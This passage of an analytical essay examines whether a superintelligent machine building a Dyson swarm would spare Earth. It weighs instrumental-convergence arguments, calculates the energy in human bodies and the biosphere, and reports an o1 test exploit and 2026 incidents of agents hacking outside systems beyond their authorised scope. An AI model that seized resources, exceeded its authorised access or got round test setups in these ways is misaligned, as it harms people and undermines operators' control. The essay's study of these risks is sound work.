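| Nine-tenths | −111 °C |

Under the Mercury plan, a third of the captured light becomes usable power. If the builder sent all of that power out of the solar system, the result would roughly match the second row. The last row is close to the limit for an ideal engine. Even then, the oceans would take more than a century to freeze through, because they hold so much heat.

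Wright dismisses energy storage as negligible over the very long time a swarm would have to exist before astronomers could expect to find it, but it might matter over a human lifetime. Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require 800 years of solar output, so a builder with such a project could use up the Sun's power for centuries. Most real machinery would waste a good deal of that energy as heat, which would make the cold less severe. A builder could also beam its power to cold radiators far beyond the Earth's orbit. Some of the heat would then return to the Earth, but if the radiators were ten times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, it would be no more than 4 per cent of present sunlight.

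Enclosing the Sun would end daylight and farming on Earth, but whether the planet froze would depend on how the builder used the energy.

### The price of leaving the Earth its light

A builder that wanted to spare the Earth would give up little. The figures that follow are calculated from the sizes of the Sun and the Earth and the distance between them, not taken from published results.

The Earth catches 1.7 × 10^17 of the 3.8 × 10^26 watts the Sun emits, or one part in 2.2 billion. A builder enclosing the Sun would have to let at least that much through to preserve the Earth's natural daylight. If it let through only that much, it would lose the equivalent of one second of the Sun's output every 70 years.

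Leaving a gap in the swarm would cost more, because the Sun is a disc and not a point. If all the light came from a single point, a hole 2,500 kilometres in radius at Mercury's distance would be enough. But rays reach the Earth from every part of the Sun's face, and the hole has to let all of them through. The light on its way to the Earth fills a tapering cone, which is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. Its radius at a distance x from the Sun is

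r = R_S (1 − x/d) + R_E (x/d)

where R_S is the Sun's radius of 696,000 kilometres, R_E is the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres and d is the distance between them. Mercury's average distance is 0.387 of d, so r comes to about 430,000 kilometres. A hole of that size takes up 1.4 × 10^−5 of the sphere.

If the builder left a hole in the enclosure to keep the Earth sunlit, it would lose one second of solar output every 20 hours. That is some 30,000 times the light the Earth receives, because most of the light that goes through the hole misses the Earth. A second set of collectors further out could catch nearly all of the light that misses.

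The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun once a year, while collectors at Mercury's distance go round in 88 days. The swarm can't keep a strip empty for it, because the plane of every free orbit passes through the Sun's centre, as does the plane of the Earth's orbit. Every collector therefore either crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice in each circuit or stays in it. Those that passed through the gap would have to turn edge-on to the Sun, for up to about five hours if they crossed at right angles. The hovering reflectors that McInnes studied don't orbit, so they could in principle hold a hole open and turn it with the Earth. Someone would have to keep either system working, because a swarm that drifted out of control would gradually block the light.

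Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth would not be enough to protect the planet. The rest of the swarm would still radiate almost all the Sun's output as infrared, and some of this would hit the Earth on top of its ordinary sunlight. The planet would receive twice its present heat and warm by about 54 kelvin. To prevent this, the builder would have to turn its radiators so that they sent little heat towards the Earth's orbit. That seems possible, because the Earth takes up a tiny part of the sky as seen from any collector, but it would restrict the design of every radiator that faced the planet. It might be simpler to block all the natural light and give the Earth a lamp that supplied only the colours plants need, while the swarm's infrared kept the planet warm.

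Leaving the Earth its sunlight would be one of the smallest sacrifices the builder of a Dyson swarm could make, but whether a machine would make even that sacrifice depends on its goals.

### Heat from industry on the ground

Heat from industry on the Earth could make the planet uninhabitable long before any swarm was complete. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the present amount at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is tiny beside the 2.7 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases. But it grows with energy use, and clean power stations don't remove it. They estimate the warming ΔT from

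ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) S))^(1/4) − 1

where T is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the 1,360 watts per square metre of sunlight at the Earth's distance and A is the 30 per cent of it that the planet reflects. The table works out the power needed to reach three levels of warming that they discuss. The last column gives the number of times humanity's energy use would have to double from today.

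| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat per square metre | Total power | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 20 W | 1.0 × 10^16 W | 9 |
| 12 K | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 W | 2.2 × 10^16 W | 10 |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water | 172 W | 8.8 × 10^16 W | 12 |

Industry would reach the first threshold when the power it released equalled about 6 per cent of what the Earth receives from the Sun, and the last when it equalled 50 per cent.

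Balbi and Lingam find that growth of about 1 per cent a year would make a planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of its industrial growth. They also conclude that a civilisation confined to its own planet probably could not exceed about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale. That ceiling looks too low, since the 8.8 × 10^16 watts in the last row would score 1.09 on Sagan's formula. The thresholds are more reliable, because with exponential growth even a large error in the amount of heat shifts the date by only a few doubling times.

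Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, and they add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Panels that covered the whole globe and absorbed all the sunlight that reached them would warm it by about 27 kelvin. By contrast, nearly all the power beamed down from space would be extra heat.

These results matter much more for a machine economy than for a human one. At the growth rates of recent decades, humanity would take nearly 300 years to double its power use nine times, while an industry that doubled every seven months would take about five years. Reaching the Sun's whole output from humanity's present power use would take about 44 doublings, so an economy that grew entirely on the Earth's surface would do severe damage after a fifth of them.

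Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that this kind of damage is more important and more plausible than harm from a Dyson swarm. He thought that machines developing as fast as they could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. The arithmetic supports him on which would come first, because ground industry could overheat the planet while using less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's power, and a swarm has to be nearly complete before it takes much of the Earth's light.

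But a builder might not need so much industry on the Earth. It could send a small self-copying factory to Mercury and grow almost entirely there. Launching a swarm from the ground would be impractical, because even at the 10^16 watts of the first threshold, lifting the lightest complete swarm out of the Earth's gravity would take more than 12,000 years. The danger comes from a builder that wants a great deal of computing or manufacturing in its first few years, perhaps because it has rivals, and finds that the Earth is the quickest place to get it.

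The upper ocean would delay the warming by a year or two, so a short burst of industry would do less harm than the table indicates. A sunshade in space that blocked about 9 per cent of the sunlight would cancel the heat at the first threshold, but it would reduce harvests somewhat. Neither would protect the land. If every square metre of factory gave off a kilowatt, an industry that released 10^16 watts would cover ten million square kilometres, about the area of Canada. People would lose farms, rivers and clean air to it while the climate was still close to normal.

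## Why would a machine want ever more energy and matter?

The builder of a Dyson swarm would lose very little energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight, but a machine indifferent to people would not accept even a small loss for their sake. Many writers on AI risk therefore expect it to take the light. They argue that energy and matter help with almost any goal, so a machine built to cure cancer and one built to count grains of sand would both try to get more of them. This seems right about a machine's first power station, but showing that it would want a whole star is much harder and requires extra assumptions.

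### From a chess robot to human atoms

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, set out the argument in the form that most later work uses. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

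Omohundro's example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (March 2008) was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot does not value its own survival, but it can't win games while it is switched off, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because they would let it play more games or play better. Its goal does not count the harm to whoever had those resources before. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways such a system might take what others have. It also predicts that the system would work hard to waste less. Greater efficiency would not reduce the robot's demand for energy, because each extra joule would then let it play more chess.

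The worry predates Omohundro's paper. In a mailing-list message, *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Billy Brown (1999) could not see why a superintelligence would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that if the machine was better off with our atoms, "however slightly", everyone could die unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical. Brown replied that such a machine would invent its own ethics first.

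The best-known version of this argument is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In the August 2006 draft of his chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..."

In the chapter, this remark follows a description of a machine that can rearrange all the matter in the solar system, using factories that build things atom by atom. People die in that story because the machine rearranges everything and its goals include nothing about what was there before, although readers often take the remark to mean that human atoms are worth having. Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms. He wrote to the economist Bryan Caplan that leaving a person alive is an opportunity cost to a machine that could make paperclips out of the same atoms,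 in a list of claims that Caplan (2016) published with his replies. This version is more careful, because an opportunity cost can be very small.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine could be a brilliant planner and want nothing except paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims he lists include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

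Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He considered survival less basic than keeping one's goals, because software can move to new hardware but will work towards its present goals only if it still has them. If he is right, a machine that started out indifferent to people would usually resist changing, which counts against Brown's hope.

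Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a stronger claim than the 2012 thesis that resources are useful for many goals. Bostrom writes that even a machine that only wants to calculate digits of pi would in many situations have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" (quoted in J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*). The 2012 thesis does not by itself support the word "unlimited".

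### When a maximiser leaves something alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. The universe consists of n separate regions, and region i is in some state s_i. The machine gives each region a score and adds the scores up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The machine can act in every region at every step. Some actions use resources and some produce them. The machine picks the series of actions that gives the highest total score at the end. People live in one region, and the machine is indifferent to that region if its score there doesn't depend on the region's state.

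In the paper, a "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that replaces any resources it borrows and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a region the machine doesn't care about offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the machine's best plans, then at least one best plan includes taking something from that region. This result is weak because it shows only that the machine has no reason to avoid taking resources. But if the extra resources would also let it score higher in other regions, every best plan includes taking something.

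They then allow the machine to care a little. Let u be the best score it can get in the other regions without outside resources, v the score it can get there with the resources of the human region, and Δ the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to its total. Every best plan takes something from the human region if

v > u + Δ

A machine of this kind therefore leaves a region alone only if it values what is there enough or would gain nothing by interfering.

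The paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means burnt out. The machine can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Suppose the machine's own region is 0000, the human region is 1111, and there is no stored energy at the start. If the machine leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into ones. The table shows what it can do if it also burns human bits.

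| Human bits burned | Ones in the machine's own region |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Two | 3 |
| Four | 4 |

An indifferent machine burns all four and doubles its score. If it also values each human 1 at some fraction w of one of its own, leaving the region alone is worth 2 + 4w and burning everything is worth 4. The machine therefore burns the region if w is less than a half and spares it if w is more.

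In this example, though, the machine spares the region only because the people there happened to like ones. If they had wanted a mixture of ones and zeros, a machine that cared strongly about ones would have burned or changed nearly all the zeros. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a machine with some concern for a region may still not leave the region safe, because it may improve the region by its own standards instead of the inhabitants'.

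In the example, how much the machine takes depends on how much it can use. If it wanted only two ones, it could get them from its own region and would gain nothing by touching the human region. If the human region had a thousand bits, the machine could use only four of them. Similarly, in the paper's general result, the machine is certain to burn nearly the whole human region only if there are at least as many zeros to fix elsewhere as there are bits in that region. The theorems show only that a machine takes something, and a single solar panel in the desert would satisfy them. The conclusion that it takes everything also requires that it have a use for everything.

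Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right that plenty of energy elsewhere is not enough to protect people. The physicist Frank Tipler had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. But a machine that can still use more resources can take both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Anyone who expects it to stop at the asteroids has to show that taking the Earth's resources would hinder its goals more than help them.

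Their model also assumes that the machine works out the consequences of its actions perfectly, stands outside the world it acts on, and deals with other agents only by predicting what they will do. Only the final state counts, so a plan that takes a million years is as good as one that reaches the same state in a week. The paper acknowledges that real systems would have to rely on approximations and that the model can't show when such a system would start to behave this way.

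### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues considered a huge range of goals a machine might have, rather than one fixed goal. They found that, for most of these goals, the best actions in the environments they studied were those that kept more outcomes possible.

A choice between two doors illustrates the reasoning. One door leads to a single outcome, and the other lets the machine choose among three. If nobody knows what the machine wants, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a three in four chance that the favourite is behind the second door. With 99 outcomes behind that door, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Being switched off is like the door with one outcome, so most goals favour staying on. Energy and matter usually widen the machine's choice too, which is why people cite the theorem in arguments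 about resources.

This gives a reason to expect power-seeking without assuming that anyone built the machine to maximise paperclips. But the theorem applies to machines that always choose the best action in a small, fully known environment. It also assumes that goals are spread evenly over the outcomes, and the result about reaching more final outcomes holds only if the machine is patient enough to care mostly about where it ends up. The theorem doesn't predict which goals training produces, because training doesn't pick goals at random.

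Taking resources can also close off options. Dismantling a planet supplies material for many projects but rules out any that need the planet itself. A machine unsure what it would want later might have reason to leave complicated things intact, at least until it had studied them.

### Why not a modest machine?

Many goals can be completed. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers to speed up the search. That machine would have no more use for computers once it had found the proof. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping on the way to invent new technology or take anyone's atoms would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* acknowledges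 that some goals, such as using as few resources as possible, would limit a machine's growth.

Yudkowsky's simplest argument against relying on machines with modest goals is that companies would go on to build ambitious ones. He made it in 2024 in a series of posts that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Similarly, some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others still become billionaires. A world of modest machines would therefore be safe only until somebody built an ambitious one that the others could not stop.

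He also argues that ambition comes with ability. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn, although it has no passion for chess, because fighting for pawns is part of its general search for winning moves. Someone could write a version that gives away a pawn when its win is certain, but that would take extra code. In the same way, companies train AI systems on harder and harder problems, and a system that gives up easily doesn't solve them.

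This explains why AI systems would become persistent better than it explains why they would want unlimited resources. A customer who pays for a cancer drug wants it at a known price, and a system that seized other people's laboratories to make it would fail commercially as well as break the law. Companies therefore have reason to select systems that do a job thoroughly and stop when it is done. The danger is that companies can test whether a system will stop only on small jobs. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people who seem to have no ambition have never been offered the universe, so it isn't clear that they would turn it down.

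#### A satisficer might build a maximiser

The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent might "satisfice", or accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing machine that wanted a thousand paperclips would stop looking once it found a reliable way to get them.

Yudkowsky objects that a machine designed to accept any good-enough plan may not stay modest, because one plan that easily qualifies is to build a second machine that maximises. That plan might even take the least effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same objection and call building a powerful sub-agent a "surefire" way to satisfice.

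The objection shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, because a satisficer might build a maximiser, but it doesn't show that this is likely. A satisficer accepts any plan above its threshold, and most of those plans might be ordinary ones, such as buying a paperclip machine. Which plan it finds first depends on how it searches, which neither source analyses. The risk seems greatest when the task is so hard that no ordinary plan reaches the threshold.

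A machine that maximises might keep using resources even if its goal has a limit, such as making a thousand paperclips. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that it could never be completely certain it had made them. It might go on counting them and building better instruments to count them with, because each check would slightly raise its chance of success. This is a fair warning about a machine that has no other goals, but the benefit of checking shrinks very quickly. Once the machine is 99.9999 per cent sure, further checking can add at most one part in a million to its expected score, and a slight preference for saving energy would be enough to make it stop.

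#### One open-ended goal among many

Yudkowsky's most important argument is that a machine with many goals would want to enclose the whole Sun if even one of those goals had no limit. Developers train modern AI systems by automatically adjusting their internal settings until they perform well, and nobody knows exactly what goals result. Yudkowsky expects a messy mix of perhaps a hundred. He thinks a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort, because the limits have to be added, so at least one of the hundred would probably have no limit. The machine could always do a little better on that goal by using one more unit of energy.

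The arithmetic depends on how common unlimited goals are. If each of a hundred parts independently had a 1 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be over 99 per cent, and if each had a one in ten thousand chance, it would be only 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how common unlimited goals are in any AI system, and the claim that they are simpler is an empirical claim about how training works.

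If a machine had an open-ended goal, that goal would not need to be strong. A machine adds up its reasons, and once its limited goals are as well satisfied as they can be, they no longer affect what it does with the next unit of energy. Even a very weak open-ended goal would then determine how the machine used that energy, as long as nothing weighed against it. By the same reasoning, even a weak preference that people should live could lead the machine to spare them.

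This is the best argument for expecting a machine to want a star, because it doesn't require the machine to be obsessed with one thing. Its weak point is the assumption that the machine adds up its goals and acts on the total. People have open-ended wishes, such as wanting to know more, and most don't organise their lives around them. A machine that followed rules or habits, or did each job as a good employee would, might have open-ended interests without ever planning to use the Sun to pursue them.

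#### Impatience

A machine might also value later results less than earlier ones, which economists call discounting. People sometimes suggest this as a safeguard, because a machine that cared only about the next hour would never start a project that took decades.

The effect of the discount depends on how fast it reduces value compared with how fast the machine can grow. Suppose the value of a result halves with every year of delay. When the Mercury plan finishes after 31 years, each unit of power is worth about one two-billionth as much, but there are about 40 quadrillion times as many units, so the finished swarm is still worth some 20 million times the first array. If the value halved every month, the finished swarm would be worth practically nothing. As long as value is proportional to power, the machine gains by continuing to grow whenever the swarm's power doubles in less time than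 the discount takes to halve the value of a result.

Discounting would therefore have to be extremely steep to rule out a swarm. Such steep discounting would also be dangerous, because an impatient machine would want the nearest resources and so have more reason to crowd its industry onto the Earth.

### From "useful" to "everything"

Philosophers have recently examined Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence more closely, and most of their criticism concerns its inference from "this would help with many goals" to "many agents will probably pursue it". Gallow, who worked on the question as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, thinks the inference is bad because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time that he values more and would probably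 fail. He complains that people who say a machine "will be incentivised" to get resources often show only that resources would be useful to it, then assume that it will probably pursue them.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. He proves that for any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. That alone does not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that some choices are likely, so Gallow also assigns probabilities to the possible desires and calculates which choices the machine would be more likely to make. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

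Gallow's third tilt resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but he denies that having more choices is the same as having more power or resources. More options can even be a burden, because choosing among them takes effort, and people often prefer a short list picked for them.

A defender of convergence can reply that pursuing more energy and matter would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who claims that the machine would face few of them is already guessing at its desires. This is logically correct, but we do know something about the physical resources required. In the Mercury plan, the first square kilometre of panels supplies the energy to build hundreds more within five years. If a machine wants anything that takes energy and can wait five years for it, it will get more by building the panels first,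 unless it dislikes something about building them. Gallow's random desires include a vast number of strange dislikes of that kind. It isn't obvious that training would produce either these dislikes or unlimited goals.

In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), Thorstad focuses on how much power machines would seek. He argues that the leading theorems fail to establish that machines would seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. This seems to be the most damaging objection to the formal work, and the toy world of bits supports it, since a machine can take "something" from every region and leave people nearly everything they have. Answering the objection requires a reason from outside the theorems to think that the machine would want more without limit. Yudkowsky tries to supply one with his argument about a hundred goals.

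Sharadin questions the idea of "promoting" a goal in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Defenders of instrumental convergence assume that getting resources promotes many different goals, so they need an account of what promotion is. One view in philosophy is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, and another is that the action has to fit the goal in the right way. Sharadin argues that both views weaken the alarming conclusion rather than support it. His argument works best against informal versions of instrumental convergence. The formal models can do without the idea of promotion, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the total value of complete plans and pick the highest.

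Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. His *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts. Two options often can't be ranked by how much power they give until one knows what the agent wants. A politician and a painter, for example, would disagree about whether a seat in parliament or a free year gives more power. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that gives control over practically everything is better than the alternatives for almost any goal, so it can be ranked without knowing the goal.

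That exception fits a machine that could build a Dyson swarm. The critics' objections are persuasive for ordinary systems, where grabbing resources is slow, risky and often irrelevant to the system's goals, but they are much weaker for a machine that could take a star's energy with little risk. The objection about degree still applies, because a machine might have an excellent reason to take control, so that nobody could interfere with its plans, and still have a use for only a millionth of the Sun.

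The argument that a machine would want ever more energy and matter is strongest for energy, since every physical process needs it, and weakest for human bodies, which contain little matter and have plenty of substitutes.

### What AI systems do now

In his 2024 reply, Yudkowsky cited as evidence an incident with o1, then a new OpenAI model. OpenAI had given it a security exercise that involved breaking into a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and briefly tried to repair the program. When that failed, it started a fresh copy with a command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky saw this as an early sign of a system that "goes hard", meaning one that looks for a way round every obstacle.

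Later systems have gone much further than that example. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. During tests of their hacking skill, some broke into the computers of outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. This supports part of Omohundro's argument, because the agents obtained access nobody had given them when it helped with their task, and they treated barriers as problems to solve.

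The public accounts mostly connect this behaviour with a particular task or test, so it falls short of an open-ended want for resources. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have no use for anything once the task is over. The milk-fetching machine might break down a locked door to reach the shop and still have no reason to take the Sun's energy. Clearer evidence would be an agent that went on collecting computing power or money after finishing its work, did so across unrelated jobs, and kept what it collected for no purpose its operators had set.

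The absence of such behaviour in present systems would prove little, because none has had the chance to take a star or anything like it. A persistent agent with no open-ended goal of its own could also become dangerous in this way if an operator gave it a task with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible.

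## How much would it gain by taking human matter, or lose by leaving it?

Even a machine that wanted unlimited energy and matter would find very little of either in human bodies. The figures below are simple calculations from round, widely used inputs, except where a source is cited.

### What bodies and forests contain

The world's roughly 8.2 billion people weigh perhaps 50 kilograms each on average, counting children, or about 4 × 10^11 kilograms in total. That is a little over a trillionth of Mercury's mass. A kilogram of body is mostly water, with some fat and protein, and releases around 10 megajoules if it burns completely. One body therefore holds about 500 megajoules, as much as fifteen litres of petrol. Together, all human bodies hold about 4 × 10^18 joules, which the Sun emits in 11 nanoseconds.

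Burning gets very little energy out of matter, and other methods would in principle get far more.

| Way of using all human bodies | Energy | Time the Sun takes to emit it |
|---|---|---|
| Burning them | 4 × 10^18 J | 11 nanoseconds |
| Fusing their hydrogen into helium | 2.6 × 10^25 J | 0.07 seconds |
| Dropping them into a black hole | 2.1 × 10^27 J | 5.5 seconds |
| Converting all their mass to energy | 3.7 × 10^28 J | A minute and a half |

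Matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of how far a civilisation could ever reach. The solar system has no known black hole, and nobody knows how to turn a whole lump of matter into energy. A machine that learned how could use any matter, so seawater would work as well as human bodies. The oceans have more than three billion times the mass of all human bodies.

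The materials in a human body are also easy to find elsewhere. All living people together contain about 30,000 tonnes of iron, an amount the world's steelworks produce in about eight minutes. They contain about 74 million tonnes of carbon, and the carbon dioxide in the air holds about 12,000 times as much.

All living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly four-fifths of it in plants, and their dry matter weighs about twice that. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, burning all of it would release 2 × 10^22 joules, some 5,000 times the energy in human bodies. The Sun emits that much in about 50 microseconds.

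Nate Soares thinks this energy would be worth taking. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't done the calculation for years. His figure is about right for land. An average square metre of land carries living matter containing about 134 megajoules and receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day, so burning that matter would yield as much energy as a little over eight days of sunlight. The figure is about two and a half days averaged over the whole globe, including oceans, and more than a month for dense rainforest.

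For a machine that doesn't have a swarm yet, humanity's current energy use is a better comparison than the Sun's output. At that rate of use, the energy in the biosphere would last 33 years, so it would be a large reserve of fuel in the first years after a takeover. The energy in human bodies would last two and a half days. Coal could replace both, and it would be easier to collect because it lies in thick seams and doesn't move. The world's proven coal reserves hold about as much energy as all living things, and in about nine days coal mines produce as much energy as all human bodies contain.

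### Matter for computing

A machine might also want matter to compute with. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the most that a given lump of matter could do. His starting point is that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. Turning a 0 into a 1 is a change of this kind. To do it in a time Δt, a computer needs an average energy of at least

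E = πħ / 2Δt

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. It doesn't matter whether the energy goes to a few fast parts or many slow ones, because the total comes out the same.

A kilogram of matter has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules by E = mc², which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Its memory is limited by the number of distinct states the matter can take, which is about 10^31 bits' worth for a kilogram in a one-litre box. Laptops fall far short of both limits because nearly all their energy remains in the form of mass and they use a huge number of electrons to store each bit.

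Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for limits a thousand times lower for a computer that does many things at once and a billion times lower for one that works step by step. For a more realistic machine that stores data in atomic nuclei, the paper's limit is about 10^39 operations a second.

If a machine ever got close to such limits, more matter would be valuable to it however much sunlight it had, because doubling its mass would double its maximum possible speed. That would give it a reason to want planets, but human bodies would still add only about a trillionth to what Mercury could do.

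In practice, power and cooling would probably run short first. Each time a computer erases a bit, it must release a minimum amount of heat, k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 280 kelvin this is 2.7 × 10^−21 joules. Suppose each kilogram of computer performed 10^39 operations a second and every operation erased one bit. The Sun's whole output would then run only about 140,000 tonnes of computers, which is less than the weight of two large aircraft carriers. (Computers can in principle avoid this heat by never erasing anything, and in that case matter would again be the limit.)

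Cooling would take far more material than the processors. To shed the Sun's whole output at 280 kelvin, the machine would need about 10^24 square metres of radiator, which at one kilogram per square metre would have more than three times Mercury's mass. Running colder would let it compute more per joule, but each halving of the temperature multiplies the radiator area by sixteen. Wright found in 2020 that building larger and colder swarms therefore brings strongly diminishing returns, and concluded in 2023 that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot swarm. A builder that insisted on running cold might still use the Earth for radiators, but human bodies would supply less than a trillionth of the material it needed.

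### "Space is big"

People who want AI development to go faster, some of whom call themselves effective accelerationists, often use numbers like these to argue that nobody has anything to fear. They say the solar system is so big that a superintelligence could take the rest of it and leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky argues against this in his 2024 posts, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, by comparing the Sun's light to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth receives 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault can afford $77, but a stranger who asks him for it should not expect to get it.

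Yudkowsky is claiming only that a rich agent won't give up even a tiny part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't have, not that Arnault never does any good. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after a little over two billion gifts of $77, and he could spend it on many more than two billion things.

This seems right as an answer to the argument from size. The solar system was just as big when people drained marshes for farmland, and its size didn't protect the frogs. The comparison is less useful for predicting what a machine would do, because Arnault might well pay $77 for something he cared about slightly. Yudkowsky accepts this. He thinks the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the owner wants to spend the money, rather than on the size of the fortune.

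The price of $77 is also too low for the simplest way of sparing the Earth's light, which is to leave a hole in the swarm. A hole at Mercury's distance from the Sun would lose about 30,000 times the light that reaches the Earth, or about $2.4 million on Arnault's scale, unless collectors further out caught the light that missed the planet.

### Does taking it yield more than it costs?

Soares argues that an indifferent machine would take the biosphere if it got more energy out than it spent getting it, even though the Sun has much more. The machine doesn't have to choose between them, so it would then take the Sun as well.

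The test should be corrected to count what else the equipment could have been doing. While a swarm is growing, every robot and factory is scarce. In the Mercury plan, a square metre of collector delivers about 3,000 watts, so in under two days it gathers as much energy as burning a human body would release, and it keeps collecting after that. A robot that spent those two days capturing and burning a person would have been more useful making collectors. Once growth stops and machines stand idle, small gains become worth having, and the test is as easy to pass as Soares suggests.

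Human bodies would be a poor source of energy and material. Burning a body in a power station would yield more energy than was used to transport it there, at least over a few hundred kilometres. But people live all over the world and would hide and fight back, while the same fuel and atoms are available in bulk from mines, air and sea. A machine intelligence might take bodies last, after it had used up the better sources, though by then people would probably have died from the loss of everything else.

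The biosphere is a better source of energy. People already cut and burn wood at a profit, so at least some of it would be worth harvesting with technology no better than ours. Soares thinks the extra energy would speed up a machine's thinking, designs or space probes. That is plausible for a machine short of fuel in its first years, but coal could help about as much, and the machine would need equipment to collect and burn either. Stripping the forests and fields would kill most people, whether or not the energy was worth the effort.

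The land under the plants is worth more than the plants. On an average piece of land, solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce as much energy in six weeks as burning all the plants there, and they would keep producing it for decades. A builder could start with deserts, but industry that doubles every few months would soon fill them. Much of the best land is flat, near water and already connected to roads and power lines, which is why people live on it or farm it. A builder in a hurry would clearly gain by taking the land.

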